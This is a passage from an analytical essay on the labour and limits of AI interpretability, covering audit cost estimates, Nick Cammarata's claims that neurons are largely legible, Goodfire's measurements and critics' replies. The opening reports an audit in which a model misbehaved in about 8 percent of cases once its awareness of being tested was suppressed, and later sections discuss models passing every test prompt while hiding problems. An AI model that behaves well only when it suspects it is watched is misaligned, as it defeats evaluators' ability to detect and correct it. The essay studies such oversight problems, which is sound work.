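where α sets the strength of the change. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Directions from feature dictionaries, on which the field had spent years, worked no better.

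The true rate could be higher than 8 percent, because the method only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because altering a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. Still, the rough estimate of 8 percent was much more informative than the misleading figure of zero.

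Nobody has published the hours this audit took. If five people worked on it full-time for three months, it took 1.25 person-years. Labelling ten million features by hand would take about 740 times as long. Even if machines wrote nearly all the labels and people spent a minute checking each one, it would take at least 80 times as long. Someone would then have to find the features related to being tested, change them and run the tests, because the labels alone wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

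The labour should also grow slowly with model size. A researcher needs two prompts whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion, so the scaling exponent *b* for this question could be close to zero. Reverse engineers save labour in the same way when they look for one flaw in a large program and leave most of the code unread. The total labour depends on the number of questions. At 1.25 person-years each, a hundred audits would take 125 person-years, and researchers would have to repeat many of them for every new model.

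This comparison leaves out the earlier research through which the team learned to work with activations. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to investigate, because a drop to exactly zero looked suspicious. If awareness of the tests had cut the rate from 8 percent to 5, the researchers might have mistaken the drop for a genuine improvement.

### Are neurons legible after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire challenged the evidence that had made complete understanding look difficult. Cammarata had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and helped run OpenAI's 2023 attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the team misread the best-known examples of superposition, the supposed mixing of unrelated features in the same neurons.

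One of those examples was the car feature that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the feature there, later neurons should combine the dog neurons' signals to recover it, but Cammarata found that none do. Another was the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

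Cammarata blames much of the confusion on InceptionV1's design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

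If this is right, the hours needed per neuron (*h*) may not increase much with network size, and may be lower than the 1.8 hours that Shah's guess implies. Cammarata says the improved network is the first substantial one he feels he mostly understands, after "many months" of studying both image and language models. If one person-year of that went into a network with about 10,000 neurons, each neuron took 11 minutes. This is a rough guess, and Cammarata benefited from years of earlier research on almost the same network.

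The results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that newer and more accurate vision models were slightly harder to interpret. Their participants were untrained and saw randomly chosen units, whereas Cammarata is an expert who was judging a network he had redesigned. An expert can recognise subtler patterns but can also convince himself that he sees patterns that aren't there.

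Cammarata reports similar results for language models. A neuron can respond strongly in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak responses people include and on what counts as a single job.

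Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with a single function and expanded from it. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixes unrelated things.

On 10 November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a different Qwen model and described each neuron in words. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong responses from its description undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from disabling the neuron.

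But random text is an easy comparison. A neuron that responds to Colorado may be easy to distinguish from one that responds to recipes, but not from one that responds to western American states in general. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, though they say that usually only a few of these meanings are important.

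They also found that most neuron activity is weak and has little effect. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. But if loss scales as training compute to the power −0.05, a 2.9 percent increase is equivalent to training with over 40 percent less compute. Some of what a model learns late in training could therefore depend on the weak activity that these descriptions leave out.

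### From neurons to mechanisms

Critics doubted that legible neurons would change much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and objected that the post gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

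Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. He said his findings were not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The critics made these comments before Goodfire published its November measurements. Those measurements partly address Potts's complaint about a hunch, but they don't establish how neurons work together.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose main function he thinks people can identify. Hilton's presumably estimates how much of the computation people can explain. If a model has 140 million neurons, the figure assumed earlier for Kimi K3, and each has 100 important links to others, the model has 14 billion links. People could label nearly every neuron well and still understand only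 a million of the links, which is less than 0.01 percent.

Tigges and colleagues do study some of these links by tracing what drives a neuron and how later neurons use its output. But explanations made one neuron at a time may not remain accurate when combined. Errors that matter little in one explanation could add up across the thousands of neurons involved in a long answer.

Using neurons instead of features also increases the work. Researchers don't have to train a dictionary or argue about its size, because a network's neurons are fixed. But 140 million neurons is 14 times the ten million features in the base case. Even spending one minute checking each machine-written description would take 1,300 person-years, or 65 if people checked only one in twenty.

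Cammarata's optimism therefore depends on automation. He wants researchers to do ordinary science on neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments at very large scale. If Hilton is right about the starting point, explaining everything would require a 10,000-fold increase in coverage, or about 13 doublings. Models would also keep growing. If they double in size every year and *b* is 1, the total amount explained would have to double about every five months to reach full coverage in ten years. No human workforce could grow that fast for ten years, but the amount of work agents do might.

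According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Such a deal could give researchers access to the internals of OpenAI's models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), forum user testingthewaters points out that nobody knows whether Goodfire's methods work on closed models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

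### Is partial understanding enough for safety?

Partial understanding is often enough to deal with a problem that people already suspect. Lindsey's team could improve the tests of Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how most of the model works, and their steering method was close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. Researchers who disagree about the prospects for complete explanations can therefore agree on much of the practical work. Amodei wrote that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to find problems.

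Unsuspected problems are harder to find. A team that investigates a hundred questions could miss the one that matters, and a model might behave well on every prompt the team tries. Tools that researchers can use without choosing a question in advance reduce this risk. Feature dictionaries and natural language autoencoders have revealed things their users weren't looking for, though people still have to decide which findings to pursue.

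testingthewaters notes that an original purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions based on ordinary text provide little evidence about such situations, because a neuron may respond differently to inputs that were rare or absent in the text. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about exceptions for the same reason.

Covering a whole model to the current standard wouldn't remove the risk either. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained. The same share of Kimi K3's neurons would be about 3 to 6 million. GPT-2 small needs only 26 attention heads to complete a sentence with the right name, so a few million neurons could easily contain a mechanism that nobody has found.
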